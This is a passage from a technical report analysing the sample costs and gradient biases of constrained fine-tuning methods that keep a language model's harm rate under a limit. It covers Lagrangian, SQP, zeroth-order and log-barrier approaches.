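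The merit function −F(θ) + ρ|J(θ) − d| measures progress. With exact information, a step in direction v lowers it by at least a constant times ‖v‖². Since the merit function is bounded below, v can be longer than ε in at most order ε⁻² steps. When v is shorter than ε, the model is close to a KKT point, with constants that depend on ν.

Sampling errors slow this progress down. If the gradient estimates are off by e_g and the cost estimate by e_v, the loss per step is of order

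e_g² + ρ · e_v.

The harm from a gradient error is proportional to the length of the step that uses it. Steps are short near a KKT point, so the harm there is second order. An error in the cost estimate, however, shifts the merit function by ρ times the error no matter how short the step is, because |J − d| has slope ±1 in J right up to the limit.

Each step makes progress of order ε², so the algorithm can tolerate gradient errors of order ε but cost errors of only order ε². The number of samples needed scales as the inverse square of the tolerated error, so each step takes order ε⁻² gradient samples and order ε⁻⁴ cost values. Over order ε⁻² steps, the totals are order ε⁻⁴ gradient samples and order ε⁻⁶ cost values.

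At ε = 0.01, the algorithm needs an estimate of the harm rate that is accurate to about 0.01 percentage points at every step. Near a harm rate of 1%, getting even the standard error down to that size takes 990,000 rollouts, or about 10¹⁰ over 10,000 steps. The theorem gives a count of 10¹², ignoring constant factors, because its bound uses the largest possible deviation of a single cost instead of the low variance of rare harms.

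Shi and Wang reduce both counts by a factor of 1/ε with recursive momentum. Instead of estimating the cost from nothing at each step, the algorithm keeps its previous estimate and adds the change. It measures the change by evaluating the same samples at the old and new parameters. If the parameters have barely moved and each sample's cost varies smoothly with them, the two values are nearly equal and the noise mostly cancels. The results are:

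| Version | Gradient samples | Cost values | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh batches | ε⁻⁴ | ε⁻⁶ | 10⁸ and 10¹² |
| Recursive momentum | ε⁻³ | ε⁻⁵ | 10⁶ and 10¹⁰ |

The full bounds also include logarithmic factors. The failure probability in these theorems is ε itself, so at ε = 0.01 the guarantee holds in 99% of runs.

The theorems guarantee that at least one of the K models produced during fine-tuning is an ε-KKT point, but they don't identify which one, and the last model may be worse. The company can still find a suitable model without new samples by choosing the one with the shortest computed direction. When all the estimates are accurate, Shi and Wang's lemmas imply that a short computed direction means a short true direction, so the chosen model is an ε-KKT point up to a constant factor.

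Shi and Wang's experiments cover 136 problems with equality constraints and 170 with inequality constraints from CUTEst, a standard collection of optimisation problems, each with at most 1,000 variables and constraints combined. For most of the equality problems, the final violation was below 0.0001, but for at least four it was above 1. Shi and Wang kept only problems on which the sampled constraint gradients met the required qualification throughout the run. The experiments therefore show how the method behaves when its hardest premise holds, but not how often it holds.

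### Making cost values as cheap as gradients

Cui and colleagues remove the extra price of cost values by replacing the merit function. They use Fletcher's augmented Lagrangian, which for one equality constraint and a maximised objective is

−F(θ) + λ(θ)(J(θ) − d) + (ρ/2)(J(θ) − d)², with λ(θ) = (∇F · ∇J) / ‖∇J‖².

The multiplier here is computed by a formula from the current parameters, so the algorithm doesn't have to learn it over many steps. The multiplier term pushes the cost towards the limit, so ρ can stay bounded. The function is also smooth at the limit, unlike the absolute value. An error in the cost now matters only in proportion to the remaining residual, as an error in a gradient does. All three estimates need only order-ε accuracy, which takes order ε⁻³ samples for each when they are computed recursively.

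Because λ(θ) contains gradients, the slope of the smooth merit function contains second derivatives, and Cui and colleagues have to assume that these change gradually. The algorithm never computes second derivatives, but it sets its step size from bounds on how fast they change. A company has no practical way to get such bounds for a language model.

The formula for λ(θ) also divides by ‖∇J‖², so a poor estimate of the cost gradient can cause a large error in λ(θ). Cui and colleagues show that if the true gradient has length at least ν, the probability that the estimate is shorter than ν/2 is at most 4e²/ν², where e is the typical error of the estimate. With ν = 0.000045 and e = 0.01, this bound is about 200,000, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. To bring the bound down to 5%, the error would have to be about 0.000005.

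The result holds only in expectation because each batch grows with the distance that the parameters have just moved, and the proof bounds those distances only on average over the whole run. The number of samples is therefore also an expected value, and an unlucky run may need more.

### Samples from a policy that changes

Shi and Wang assume that the distribution of the samples doesn't depend on the parameters, and so do Cui and colleagues. This assumption suits a problem with a fixed dataset, but rollouts come from the model itself, so every update changes their distribution.

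The company cannot restore the premise by fixing the random numbers used in sampling. With those numbers fixed, a small change in the parameters leaves most responses unchanged and turns a few into different texts. The cost of a single sample therefore stays constant and then jumps from 0 to 1, so it lacks the useful gradient that both theorems require.

The company can compare two successive models more effectively by sampling responses from the new one and weighting their costs to estimate the old model's cost. If the two models are close, most weights are near 1 and the noise in the difference largely cancels. But recursive momentum needs this cancellation for almost every possible sample, and in long responses, small changes in token probabilities can still compound into large weights. The theorem's smoothness constant would have to cover such responses. Neither paper extends its proof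 to a distribution that changes with the model.

The change affects Shi and Wang's version with fresh batches less. Its proof uses samples only to estimate the gradients and the cost at the current parameters, and it needs those estimates to be unbiased, with bounded errors. Fresh rollouts from the current policy can meet these requirements if the gradients of log π are bounded and the cost model's score is taken as the true cost. A company could then hope to rely on rates of ε⁻⁴ for gradients and ε⁻⁶ for cost values. At ε = 0.002, the rate for cost values comes to 1.6 × 10¹⁶ rollouts before constants.

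## Biased constraint gradients

Shi and Wang's theorem requires estimates of the cost gradient that are correct on average. Sampling more rollouts reduces random error but does not remove bias, which can change where training ends. A short formula gives an unbiased gradient estimate from fresh rollouts, but several common shortcuts in fine-tuning introduce bias.

### The score-function estimator

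The expected cost J(θ) depends on the parameters θ only through the probabilities of the responses. Since ∇π = π ∇log π,

∇J(θ) = Σₓ D(x) Σᵧ ∇π(y | x) c(x, y) = E[c(x, y) ∇log π(y | x)].

To use this score-function estimator, the company samples a response, gets its cost, and multiplies the cost by the gradient of the response's log-probability. The average over fresh rollouts is an unbiased estimate of ∇J. The formula contains no derivative of the cost, so the judge can be a person, another language model, or a program that checks whether an agent deleted a file. For an agent, the probability of an episode also includes the environment's behaviour, but that part doesn't depend on θ, so it drops out of the gradient.

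Subtracting any baseline b(x) from the cost doesn't bias the gradient estimate, because the probabilities sum to 1 and so E[∇log π] = 0.

The estimator is noisy when harm is rare. In the one-parameter model from the previous section, with harm rate p = σ(θ), the gradient of log π is 1 − p for a harmful response and −p for a harmless one. At p = 1%, the true cost gradient is 0.0099, while the estimate from one rollout has a standard deviation of 0.0985. In 72% of 32-rollout batches, no response is harmful, so the estimate without a baseline is exactly zero. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the gradient takes about 9,900 rollouts. Developers therefore have a reason to reuse rollouts and to limit the influence of unusual ones.

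### Where bias comes from

Write ψ for ∇log π(y | x) under the current policy.

**Stale rollouts.** If the company samples from an older policy and doesn't reweight the responses, the error for each prompt is

E_old[cψ] − E_new[cψ] = Σᵧ (π_old − π_new) c ψ.

In the one-parameter model, the estimated gradient is on average p_old(1 − p_new), while the true gradient is p_new(1 − p_new). If the harm rate has risen from 0.8% to 1.2% since the company sampled the responses, the estimate is on average two thirds of the true gradient.

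**Clipped ratios.** Weighting each old rollout by w = π_new/π_old removes that error, because E_old[wcψ] = ∇J. PPO, the algorithm in Safe RLHF, ignores a rollout's gradient once its ratio has left the allowed range in the direction that the update favours. The resulting error is

−E_old[1{ignored} · w c ψ].

Suppose the allowed range for the probability ratio is 0.9 to 1.1, and updates have cut the probability of a one-token harmful response from 1% to 0.8%. The ratio is 0.8, so the clipped cost gradient is zero, although the true gradient is 0.0079. In this case, clipping only pauses progress until the next batch. With several kinds of harmful response, clipping first removes those whose probabilities change fastest from the gradient, which also changes its direction.

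**Normalisation by a group's own spread.** Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts their average score, and divides by their standard deviation. For a prompt with harm rate q and costs of 0 or 1, a large group gives

∇q / √(q(1 − q)) = ∇(2 arcsin √q).

The update therefore lowers the average of 2 arcsin √q over prompts, while the constraint limits the average of q. A prompt with a harm rate of 0.1% gets about 16 times the weight of a prompt with a rate of 50%. With eight responses per prompt, the factor is only about 1.4 in the one-parameter model, because a group with one harmful response has a standard deviation of 0.33, far above the true value of 0.03 for the 0.1% prompt. Sampling more responses per prompt increases this bias.

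**Tail measures.** Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst share α of responses. It equals the minimum over v of v + E[max(c − v, 0)]/α, and its gradient is E[max(c − v, 0) ψ]/α at the minimising v. A batch estimate replaces the expectation with a sample average before minimising. Since

E[min over v of the sample average] ≤ min over v of E[the sample average],

the estimated CVaR is too low on average.

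Suppose 1% of responses cost 100 and the rest cost 0. The CVaR of the worst 5% is 20, but estimates from batches of 32 average 18.7. The gradient estimate is further off, averaging 27% too small in the one-parameter model, because the batches with the most harm contribute nothing to it. When a batch contains two or more harmful responses, they fill its entire worst 5%, so v becomes 100 and the estimated gradient is zero.

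*Machine learning approach to chance-constrained problems* (2019) encounters a similar difficulty with small batches. Its method uses a biased gradient of a function that is neither convex nor differentiable everywhere. The paper reports that no convergence theorem is known for this combination, and informally explains why the method converged in its experiments.

**Products and ratios from one batch.** A squared penalty on the violation has the gradient (J − d)∇J. If Ĵ and Ĝ are estimates of J and ∇J from the same n rollouts, then

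E[(Ĵ − d)Ĝ] = (J − d)∇J + Cov(c, cψ)/n.

At a harm rate of 1% and n = 32, the covariance term in the one-parameter model has the same effect as an extra violation of 3.1 percentage points. With a 1% limit, the penalty would keep pushing the harm rate down even if it were already far below the limit. Shi and Wang avoid this by using separate batches for the cost and its gradient.

Using separate batches doesn't remove the bias from a ratio. The multiplier formula of Cui and colleagues divides by ‖∇J‖², and the squared length of a noisy estimate is too large on average by the variance of that estimate. With 32 rollouts in the same example, the denominator would average about four times its true value and would be zero in 72% of batches.

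The order of the prompts can also introduce bias. Curtis and colleagues point out that developers commonly shuffle a dataset and go through it without repeating examples, which biases the batch gradients within each pass.

| Source of bias | Does a larger batch remove it? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Stale rollouts | No | Fresh rollouts or full ratio weights |
| Clipped ratios | No | Smaller changes to the policy between batches |
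| Group normalisation | No | Dividing every group by the same constant |
| Batch estimate of CVaR | Gradually | Larger batches |
| Products | Yes, in proportion to 1/n | Independent batches |
| Ratios | Gradually | Larger batches |

### Gradient bias and value bias

A Lagrangian method uses the measured cost to adjust the multiplier λ and the cost gradient to adjust the policy. Errors in these two quantities have different effects. Consider the problem

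minimise ½(x₁ − 1)² + ½(x₂ − 1)², subject to x₁ ≤ 0.

The best feasible point is (0, 1), with λ = 1. At a fixed point of the primal-dual updates with positive λ, the measured violation has to be zero, and the objective's gradient has to cancel λ times the constraint gradient. If the algorithm uses the constraint gradient (1, 0.2) instead of the correct (1, 0), these conditions are

x₁ = 0, x₁ − 1 + λ = 0, x₂ − 1 + 0.2λ = 0.

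Training settles at (0, 0.8). This point meets the constraint, but the objective is 0.52 instead of 0.50.

Now suppose the gradient is correct but the algorithm's cost estimate is 0.1 too low. The estimated violation is zero at x₁ = 0.1, so the algorithm settles at (0.1, 1) with λ = 0.9. The objective there is 0.405, which is better than at any feasible point, and the true constraint remains violated however long training continues.

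Part of this result holds for any Lagrangian method whose multiplier has no cap. The earlier bound on the average violation came from adding up the multiplier updates, and the policy gradient played no role in it. If the measured cost is too low by b on average, the bound becomes

average of (J(πₜ) − d) ≤ λ_T/(ηT) + sampling noise + b.

A biased gradient can affect this bound only through λ_T. If λ stays moderate, the average policy comes close to the limit even with poor gradients.

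But a bad enough gradient can make λ very large. If the algorithm in the example uses the constraint gradient (a, b₂) with a positive, the fixed point is x₁ = 0, λ = 1/a and x₂ = 1 − b₂/a. With (0.01, 1), this gives λ = 100 and x₂ = −99, which is feasible but has a very poor objective value. If a is zero, raising λ has no effect on x₁, and λ grows forever. If a is negative, raising λ increases the violation. The estimated gradient therefore needs to point at least partly in the direction of the true one.

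In a nonconvex problem, a biased gradient may also lead training into a different region, where the model is much less useful or the cost gradient almost vanishes. The bound covers only the average policy, not the final one.

These results suggest using fresh rollouts to measure the cost before using them for anything else. A company could update the policy with clipped gradients from slightly old rollouts, and update λ with a plain average of costs from the current model. If it also used old rollouts for λ, a rising harm rate would look lower than it was. A final test on new rollouts can detect this error, but not mistakes by the cost model in judging responses.

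### Oracles that are accurate often enough

Early convergence proofs for sequential quadratic programming with a sampled objective assumed unbiased gradients. For example, *Sequential Quadratic Optimization for Nonlinear Equality Constrained Stochastic Optimization* (2020) assumes that estimates of the objective gradient are correct on average and have bounded variance, and that the algorithm can compute the constraints and their derivatives exactly.

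*A Sequential Quadratic Programming Method with High Probability Complexity Bounds* (Berahas, Xie and Zhou, 2023) replaces the first assumption with two probabilistic oracles, which are procedures that return an estimate on request. The value oracle estimates the objective with an average absolute error of at most ε_f, and large errors have to be rare. The gradient oracle only needs to be accurate with some fixed probability above one half, and its estimates can be arbitrarily bad the rest of the time.

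A gradient that counts as accurate can still have an error of up to ε_g, and that error may point in the same direction every time. The oracle's error may exceed ε_g when the algorithm can still make large progress, because a rough direction is good enough far from a solution.

The method reaches an ε-KKT point in order ε⁻² iterations with overwhelmingly high probability. The proof assumes that the merit function's weight on the objective settles at a positive value, and it requires ε to exceed a floor that grows in proportion to ε_g and √ε_f. The stationarity measure uses the square root of the constraint violation, so the violation is at most of order ε².

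Berahas and colleagues tested the method on 35 equality-constrained problems from the CUTEst collection, with up to 12 noise levels and five random seeds each. When the objective values were exact, the method's advantage over the 2020 method grew as they added noise to the gradients. When the objective values were noisy compared with the gradients, the older method, which doesn't use objective values, did slightly better. All the added noise had mean zero, so the experiments didn't test robustness to bias.

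### The method of Curtis, Qu and Robinson

Curtis and colleagues extend this approach to problems with equality constraints and nonnegative variables, which can represent an inequality through a slack variable. Let f be the objective to minimise and h(x) = 0 the equality constraints. Their problem also includes a convex regularisation term, which the description below leaves out. Each iteration works as follows:

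1. **Reduce the violation.** Compute a step v that lowers ‖h + ∇hᵀv‖, the violation predicted by a linear approximation. The step keeps the variables nonnegative, and a parameter α limits its length. This uses no samples.
2. **Improve the objective.** Estimate the objective gradient as g, then choose the u that minimises gᵀ(v + u) + ‖v + u‖²/(2α), subject to ∇hᵀu = 0 and nonnegative variables. The condition on u preserves the predicted reduction in violation.
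3. **Set the weight.** Lower τ, the weight on the objective in the merit function τf + ‖h‖, if the combined step s = v + u would otherwise not reduce the merit function enough according to the approximation.
4. **Test the step.** Draw independent estimates of f at x and x + s, and compute the change in the merit function.
5. **Accept or reject.** If the step passes, move to x + s and increase α, up to its initial value. Otherwise stay at x, reduce α, and draw new estimates.

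The step passes if

estimated change in merit ≤ −η₁ · [τ‖s‖²/(2α) + ‖h‖ − ‖h + ∇hᵀv‖] + 2ε̄_f,

where η₁ is a constant below 1/3. The bracket measures how much progress the step should make. The term 2ε̄_f allows for errors in the two objective estimates, so the algorithm sometimes accepts a step that makes the merit function slightly worse. The user has to supply ε̄_f, which must be at least as large as the average error ε_f.

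The method can work with biased gradients mainly because of the test. A poor gradient produces a poor trial step, but the algorithm takes that step only if separate estimates of the objective support it. The trial step also differs from the step with the true gradient by at most α‖g − ∇f‖.

The oracle conditions resemble those of Berahas and colleagues. Objective values need a small average error and few large errors. With probability above one half, the gradient error must be at most

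max{ε_g, κ√(‖s‖² + ‖h‖ − ‖h + ∇hᵀv‖)}

for some constant κ. The gradient estimates also need a fixed upper bound on their length, which Curtis and colleagues use to prove that τ stays positive instead of assuming it. A strong constraint qualification has to hold at every iteration.

An iteration is "true" if its gradient and objective estimates are accurate enough, which must happen with probability above one half. Once α is small enough, every true iteration passes the test and increases α. Since true iterations outnumber the others in the long run, α can't keep shrinking. Enough iterations therefore have accurate estimates and an α that isn't too small, and each one lowers the merit function by order ε², apart from an allowance for errors in the objective estimates. Because the merit function is bounded below, order ε⁻² iterations are enough. The probability of needing more than t iterations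 falls exponentially once t is large enough.

This bound counts iterations, not samples. The floor on ε is proportional to √ε_f, so the objective values must be accurate to order ε². If the company obtained them by averaging independent samples, each value would take order ε⁻⁴ samples, for a total of order ε⁻⁶. Shi and Wang's count of cost values with fresh batches grows at the same rate.

### Exact constraints and the fine-tuning problem

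Neither theorem settles the fine-tuning case, because both papers assume that the algorithm knows the constraints exactly and has to sample only the objective.

Curtis and colleagues' method uses exact constraints in two places. Step 1 computes v from h and ∇h, so a biased cost gradient would point v in the wrong direction for reducing the violation. The merit function contains ‖h‖, so a biased cost estimate would affect the acceptance test.

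The test can't detect that second error. In the two-variable example, suppose the algorithm's cost estimate is 0.1 too low and it has reached x₁ = 0.1. A step back to x₁ = 0 would remove the true violation, but the measured violation is already zero, and the step would worsen the objective. With accurate objective values and a small enough tolerance, the test would reject the step.

The theorems fit better when the constraint uses a fixed set of stored responses, as in Entesari and Fazlyab's method. A company could compute that constraint exactly by processing the whole set at every step. Berahas and colleagues leave sampled constraints to future work and expect them to require significant changes to the algorithm and the analysis.

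Other theorems cover sampled constraints. In *Conservative Stochastic Optimization with Expectation Constraints* (2020), each random sample gives an objective gradient, a constraint value and a constraint gradient, but the objective and constraints must be convex. *Stochastic Approximation for Expectation Objective and Expectation Inequality-Constrained Nonconvex Optimization* (2023) drops the convexity requirement and shows that, under MFCQ, its method's iterates have limit points that satisfy the KKT conditions. *A SPIDER-type stochastic subgradient method for expectation-constrained nonconvex nonsmooth optimization* (2025) proves that its method reaches an ε-KKT point in expectation, even for functions with kinks.

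A theorem applies to fine-tuning with the shortcuts above only if it allows sampled constraints, a distribution that changes with the policy, and a lasting bias in the constraint gradient.

### The error floor

A constant bias limits how close training can get to a KKT point. Suppose the company estimates the cost gradient as ∇J + e, where e stays the same however many rollouts it uses. If training settles where ∇F = λ(∇J + e), then

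‖∇F − λ∇J‖ = λ‖e‖.

The stationarity error measured with the same λ can't fall below λ‖e‖. In the example with the wrong constraint gradient, λ is 1 and ‖e‖ is 0.2, so the error is 0.2. A hundred times as many rollouts would cut the random error to a tenth but leave the 0.2 unchanged.

The multiplier λ can be large under a tight limit, but the constraint gradient ∇J is then often small, so the relative bias is more informative than the absolute bias. If the bias e is 20% as long as ∇J, the stationarity error is 20% of λ‖∇J‖, which is close to 20% of the length of the objective gradient.

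The theorem of Curtis and colleagues requires ε to be more than about 6.3 times ε_g, even with the most favourable constants its conditions allow. To guarantee ε = 0.01, the error in an accurate objective gradient would have to stay below about 0.0016. The ε⁻² rate therefore applies only above this floor, and to guarantee a smaller ε the company has to reduce the bias as well as run more iterations.

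With sampled constraints, if constant biases b_g in the gradients and b_v in the cost remain after averaging, progress may stop once ε² is about b_g² + ρb_v, where ρ is the penalty weight. This rough estimate informally extends Shi and Wang's formula for the progress lost to estimation errors, because their theorem assumes unbiased estimates.

Suppose b_g = 0.02, ρ = 5 and the company measures the harm rate 0.1 percentage points too low. Ignoring constants, the floor is about 0.07. The feasibility condition at ε = 0.07 would permit a harm rate of 8% under a 1% limit. With the same error, a Lagrangian method that settles with a positive multiplier would end at only 1.1%. The worst-case analysis is loose because it assumes the error in the measured cost does as much damage as possible at every step.

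If the company knows that its measured cost is below the true cost by at most b, it can train against a limit of d − b. By the earlier tightening argument, this lowers the reward by at most b/ζ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. With b = 0.001 and ζ = 0.01, the reward could fall by as much as 0.1.

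## Training without constraint gradients

The methods so far use the score-function estimator, which needs the gradient of log π but not the gradient of the judge. Constraint gradients are therefore missing only when the company can't or chooses not to compute how its settings affect the probabilities of responses.

For example, a vendor may keep a model's weights behind an interface, so the company sees responses and can adjust only what the interface exposes. The company may instead use evolution-style search to save the memory that computing gradients needs. This method changes the weights at random, scores each changed model and moves towards the better ones. Or the company may be tuning the settings of a pipeline around the model, such as a content filter's threshold or the number of documents a search tool retrieves. No formula gives the probability of the pipeline's final response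 as a function of those settings.

Zeroth-order methods work in all these cases because they use only measured rewards and costs. Below, P is the number of settings or parameters the company adjusts. The literature usually calls this number d, but this report uses d for the limit.

### One-point and two-point estimates

Let θ be the current settings and J(θ) the expected cost. The company picks a random direction u of length 1 and a small radius μ, moves to θ + μu, and measures the cost there as Ĵ(θ + μu). The one-point estimate of the gradient is

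(P/μ) · Ĵ(θ + μu) · u.

The two-point estimate also measures the cost on the opposite side:

(P/(2μ)) · [Ĵ(θ + μu) − Ĵ(θ − μu)] · u.

Averaged over random directions, both estimates equal the gradient of a smoothed J, whose value at each point is the average of J over a ball of radius μ around that point. A smaller radius brings this gradient closer to the true one.

The variance of the one-point estimate also grows without limit as the radius μ shrinks, even when every measurement is exact (Usmanova, As and colleagues, 2022, *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*). This is because the estimate contains the whole value of J divided by μ, and most of that value is unrelated to the slope. The two-point estimate subtracts the part common to both measurements, so with exact measurements its variance depends on how steep J is.

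The estimate includes the factor P because a random direction captures little of the gradient. The component of the gradient along u has a mean squared length of only ‖∇J‖²/P. Multiplying by P makes the estimate correct on average but raises its mean squared length to about P‖∇J‖². With exact measurements, reducing the typical error to a tenth of the gradient's length takes 100(P − 1) pairs, which is 900 for ten settings and about 700 billion for 7 billion weights.

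Measurement noise can increase the number of rollouts needed even more than P does. Suppose a pipeline has ten settings, a harm rate near 1% and a gradient of length 0.05, so moving 0.1 in the steepest direction changes the harm rate by half a percentage point. If the company uses μ = 0.1 and one independent rollout on each side, it needs about 2 million pairs to reach the accuracy that 900 pairs would give without noise. Halving μ would quadruple the 2 million.

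### What shared randomness cancels

The company could reduce the noise by using the same prompts and random numbers for both settings it compares. *Gradient-Free Methods for Stochastic Convex Optimization with Stochastic Functional Constraints* (Abronin, Gasnikov and Dvinskikh, 2026) analyses this case for convex objectives and constraints. Each pair of calls evaluates two settings with one shared random sample, and each call returns the reward and all m costs.

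Suppose that, for any fixed sample, the measured costs at two settings differ by at most M times the distance between the settings. The costs on the two sides then differ by at most 2μM, and dividing that difference by 2μ gives at most M. Abronin and colleagues prove that the estimate's mean squared length is at most 2PM², however small μ is. The company can therefore shrink μ until the smoothing error is negligible, without adding noise.

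Taking differences doesn't help the company find out whether it meets the limit. If every measured cost equals J(θ) plus a random offset with a standard deviation of 0.1, which depends on the prompt but not on θ, the offset cancels in the difference and one pair gives the exact slope along u. But the offset remains in each measured cost, so estimating J(θ) with a standard error of 0.002 still takes 2,500 samples. Abronin and colleagues use only differences in reward between settings, so they need no assumption about the noise in the reward's level. They do have to assume a finite variance σ² for the costs, because the multipliers depend on the measured violation.

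Their sample counts keep these two kinds of information apart. Ignoring constants, any method needs at least order P/ε² calls to learn the gradients and at least order

σ² · log(m + 1) / ε²

calls to learn the cost levels. The second bound comes from the difficulty of detecting which of m constraints is active, and it doesn't contain P. It is the inverse-square law for testing a finished model again, extended to m limits. The logarithm appears because one call measures every cost. If each call returned only one cost, the bound would be order mσ²/ε². With a separate limit on each of Safe RLHF's 14 harm categories, scoring every response in all the categories would reduce this bound by a factor of about five.

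When the objective is strongly convex, meaning it curves by at least a fixed amount in every direction, the number of calls for gradients falls to order P/ε, but the number of calls for levels stays at order 1/ε². If the constraints are linear and the company knows them exactly, it needs no constraint calls.

The algorithm of Abronin and colleagues matches these rates in P and ε. It is a Lagrangian method that works in rounds, and each round goes as follows:

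1. Choose a centre from the results of earlier rounds.
2. Draw many batches of paired calls around that centre, all at once.
3. Use the batches to improve the settings and adjust the multipliers in a series of small steps, with a new batch for each step.

Step 3 requires new batches because the multipliers depend on the errors in any batch used to update them. Reusing one batch for the whole round would leave a bias that doesn't average out over rounds. Making that bias small enough would raise the total number of calls from order ε⁻² to order ε⁻⁵ᐟ².

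Because all calls in a round can run in parallel, the number of rounds largely determines how long training takes. When the gradients change gradually, on the order of ε⁻¹ᐟ² rounds are enough. At ε = 0.01, the bound is about 41 rounds if the constants combine to 1.

The total number of calls is much less encouraging. Even with ten settings and favourable values for the problem's scale, the explicit constants in Abronin and colleagues' bound give about 7 billion calls at ε = 0.01. The upper bounds also contain R², where R is an upper limit on the multipliers. When the available reward varies by 1 and the Slater constant ζ is 0.01, Abronin and colleagues' formula gives R = 101, so R² multiplies the count by about 10,000. The lower bounds don't contain R, so a better method might avoid this factor. The upper bound for the cost levels also has a second logarithmic factor.

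The guarantee is also weak for safety because it only bounds the expected violation by ε. It assumes convexity, which holds if the company adjusts the shares of prompts sent to several finished models, because the expected cost is linear in those shares. There is no general reason to expect convexity for filter thresholds or a network's weights.

### Why sampled text breaks the premise

The assumption that each sample's cost changes gradually with the settings can fail for text. A small change in the weights can make a sample's cost jump from 0 to 1 even when the random numbers are fixed (see the section on KKT points), and no finite M satisfies the assumption when that happens.

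Shared random numbers still help, but less than the theorem implies. In the best case, each response is a single token and is harmful whenever its random number falls below the harm rate. The probability that the two sides have different outcomes then equals the difference between their harm rates. In the example with ten settings, the company would need about 260,000 pairs, compared with 2 million for independent rollouts and 900 for exact measurements. Shrinking μ from 0.1 to 0.01 would multiply the number of pairs by ten, whereas under the premise of Abronin and colleagues the variance bound would not depend on μ.

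Sharing random numbers helps less with long responses. If each of 200 tokens has a 0.1% chance of changing, about 18% of responses change somewhere. After the first changed token, the model is continuing from different text, so the rest of the response may have little in common with the original. If the costs of the original and changed responses are no more alike than those of two independent responses, sharing the random numbers reduces the noise by a factor of about 5.5. For an agent, one different command can change every later tool output, and a live website may not return the same page twice.

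The premise is much more realistic for stored responses, because their probabilities change smoothly with the weights and the company can evaluate the same responses at both settings. Constraints like those of Entesari and Fazlyab or Hounie and colleagues would therefore suit two-point estimates. But these constraints don't measure how often the model's own new responses are harmful.

### Large models

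For nonconvex problems, Usmanova and colleagues cite a bound of order P/ε⁴ measurements for zeroth-order training with known constraints and shared noise. With P = 7 billion weights and ε = 0.01, this is 7 × 10¹⁷ measurements, ignoring constant factors, which would seem to rule out gradient-free fine-tuning.

Experiments suggest that P overstates the difficulty. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023), Malladi, Gao and colleagues used two-point estimates to fine-tune models with up to 66 billion parameters. On several tasks, the results were comparable to those of ordinary fine-tuning. They argue that the slowdown depends on an effective dimension much smaller than P, because the loss of a pretrained model curves noticeably in relatively few directions. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) adjusted all the weights of models with billions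 of parameters by comparing about 30 randomly changed copies at each step. It reported better results than reinforcement learning on an arithmetic puzzle.

Neither paper trained under a separate safety limit. A low effective dimension would reduce the number of rollouts needed to find a direction that lowers harm, but not the σ²/ε² measurements needed to tell whether the model meets the limit. Many responses to arithmetic puzzles also receive a useful score, whereas at a 1% harm rate most batches of 32 responses contain no harmful ones. Ranking 30 copies of the model on 32 rollouts each would therefore mostly reflect chance.

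### Keeping every model within the limit

Lagrangian methods and the method of Abronin and colleagues may exceed the limit while they learn. Usmanova and colleagues instead aim to keep every model tried during training within the limit, with probability at least 1 − δ for the whole run.

Their method, LB-SGD, replaces the constraint with a logarithmic barrier. For one limit, it maximises

F(θ) + w · log(d − J(θ)),

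where F is the objective and w is a small positive weight. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit. The gradient of this expression is

∇F − (w / (d − J)) ∇J,

so w/(d − J) acts as the multiplier λ. With w = 0.001, λ is 0.2 when the harm rate is half a percentage point below the limit and 10 when it is 0.01 points below.

If training reaches a point where this gradient has norm at most w, the model is an ε-KKT point with ε = w. Stationarity holds because the barrier's gradient equals ∇F − λ∇J, and complementary slackness holds because λ(d − J) equals w. The cost is also strictly below the limit, whereas at the ε-KKT points discussed earlier it could exceed the limit by ε.

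LB-SGD needs a starting model that is known to be below the limit by some margin. It also needs bounds on the measurement noise and on M, which now limits how quickly the gradient of J can change. Each step works as follows:

1. Draw n rollouts from the current model and estimate the objective's gradient, the cost and the cost's gradient.
2. Compute an upper confidence bound on the cost. Its distance from the limit is the certified margin Δ.
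3. Use the estimates to compute the barrier's gradient, which gives the direction of the step.
4. Compute an upper confidence bound a on how steeply the cost can change in that direction.
5. Move a distance of at most Δ / (2a + √(ΔM)), or less if the barrier curves too sharply.

A step of length s raises the cost by at most as + Ms²/2. For steps up to the maximum length from step 5, this bound is at most Δ/2, so the new model keeps at least half the certified margin. For example, if a = 0.05 and M = 0.1, the maximum step length is 0.048 with a margin of 0.6 percentage points and 0.018 with a margin of 0.2 points. In the second case, the step would raise the harm rate by at most 0.09 points.

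The confidence bounds can fail, so Usmanova and colleagues set each one's failure probability to δ/(mT) for m constraints and T steps. By the union bound, all T models are then within their limits with probability at least 1 − δ. The company has to draw new rollouts at every step because an update is only guaranteed to keep half the previous margin. After ten steps without a new measurement, the guaranteed margin would have shrunk from 0.6 percentage points to 0.0006.

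When the company has no gradients, it estimates them by measuring costs at nearby settings, which must also be safe. Usmanova and colleagues therefore limit the radius μ in the same way as the step length. They choose directions of fixed length because a normally distributed change could occasionally be large enough to reach an unsafe model.

### How many rollouts the barrier needs

The barrier becomes very sensitive to noise near the limit. If the measured margin Δ is wrong by e, the multiplier w/Δ is wrong by about we/Δ². Halving the margin therefore quadruples the effect of the same measurement error, and the company needs 16 times as many rollouts to compensate.

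Usmanova and colleagues prove that the margin stays above a constant times w, because the barrier pushes the model back when the margin gets too small. At a margin of order w, an error of e in the cost causes an error of order e/w in the barrier's gradient. Training needs the gradient error to be no larger than order w, so the cost has to be accurate to order w², or ε². Estimating the cost that accurately takes order ε⁻⁴ rollouts per step.

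Safe steps are also short, and their size can shrink to order ε near the limit. Until training stops, the barrier's gradient is at least of order ε. Each step therefore improves the barrier objective by order ε³, so a nonconvex problem may take order ε⁻³ steps. The table gives the resulting totals without constants or logarithmic factors.

| Problem | Steps | Samples with gradients | Samples without gradients |
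|---|---|---|---|
| Nonconvex, to an ε-KKT point | ε⁻³ | ε⁻⁷ | P²ε⁻⁷ |
| Convex | ε⁻² | ε⁻⁶ | P²ε⁻⁶ |
| Strongly convex | ε⁻¹ | ε⁻⁵ | P²ε⁻⁵ |

The factor is P² instead of P because Usmanova and colleagues don't assume shared noise. Independent noise adds a term of order P²σ²/μ² to the variance of the gradient estimate, and μ has to be of order ε, so reducing the error to ε takes order P²σ²/ε⁴ measurements per step. The count for the cost level also scales as 1/ε⁴, so training without constraint gradients adds a factor of P² but doesn't change the exponent of ε.

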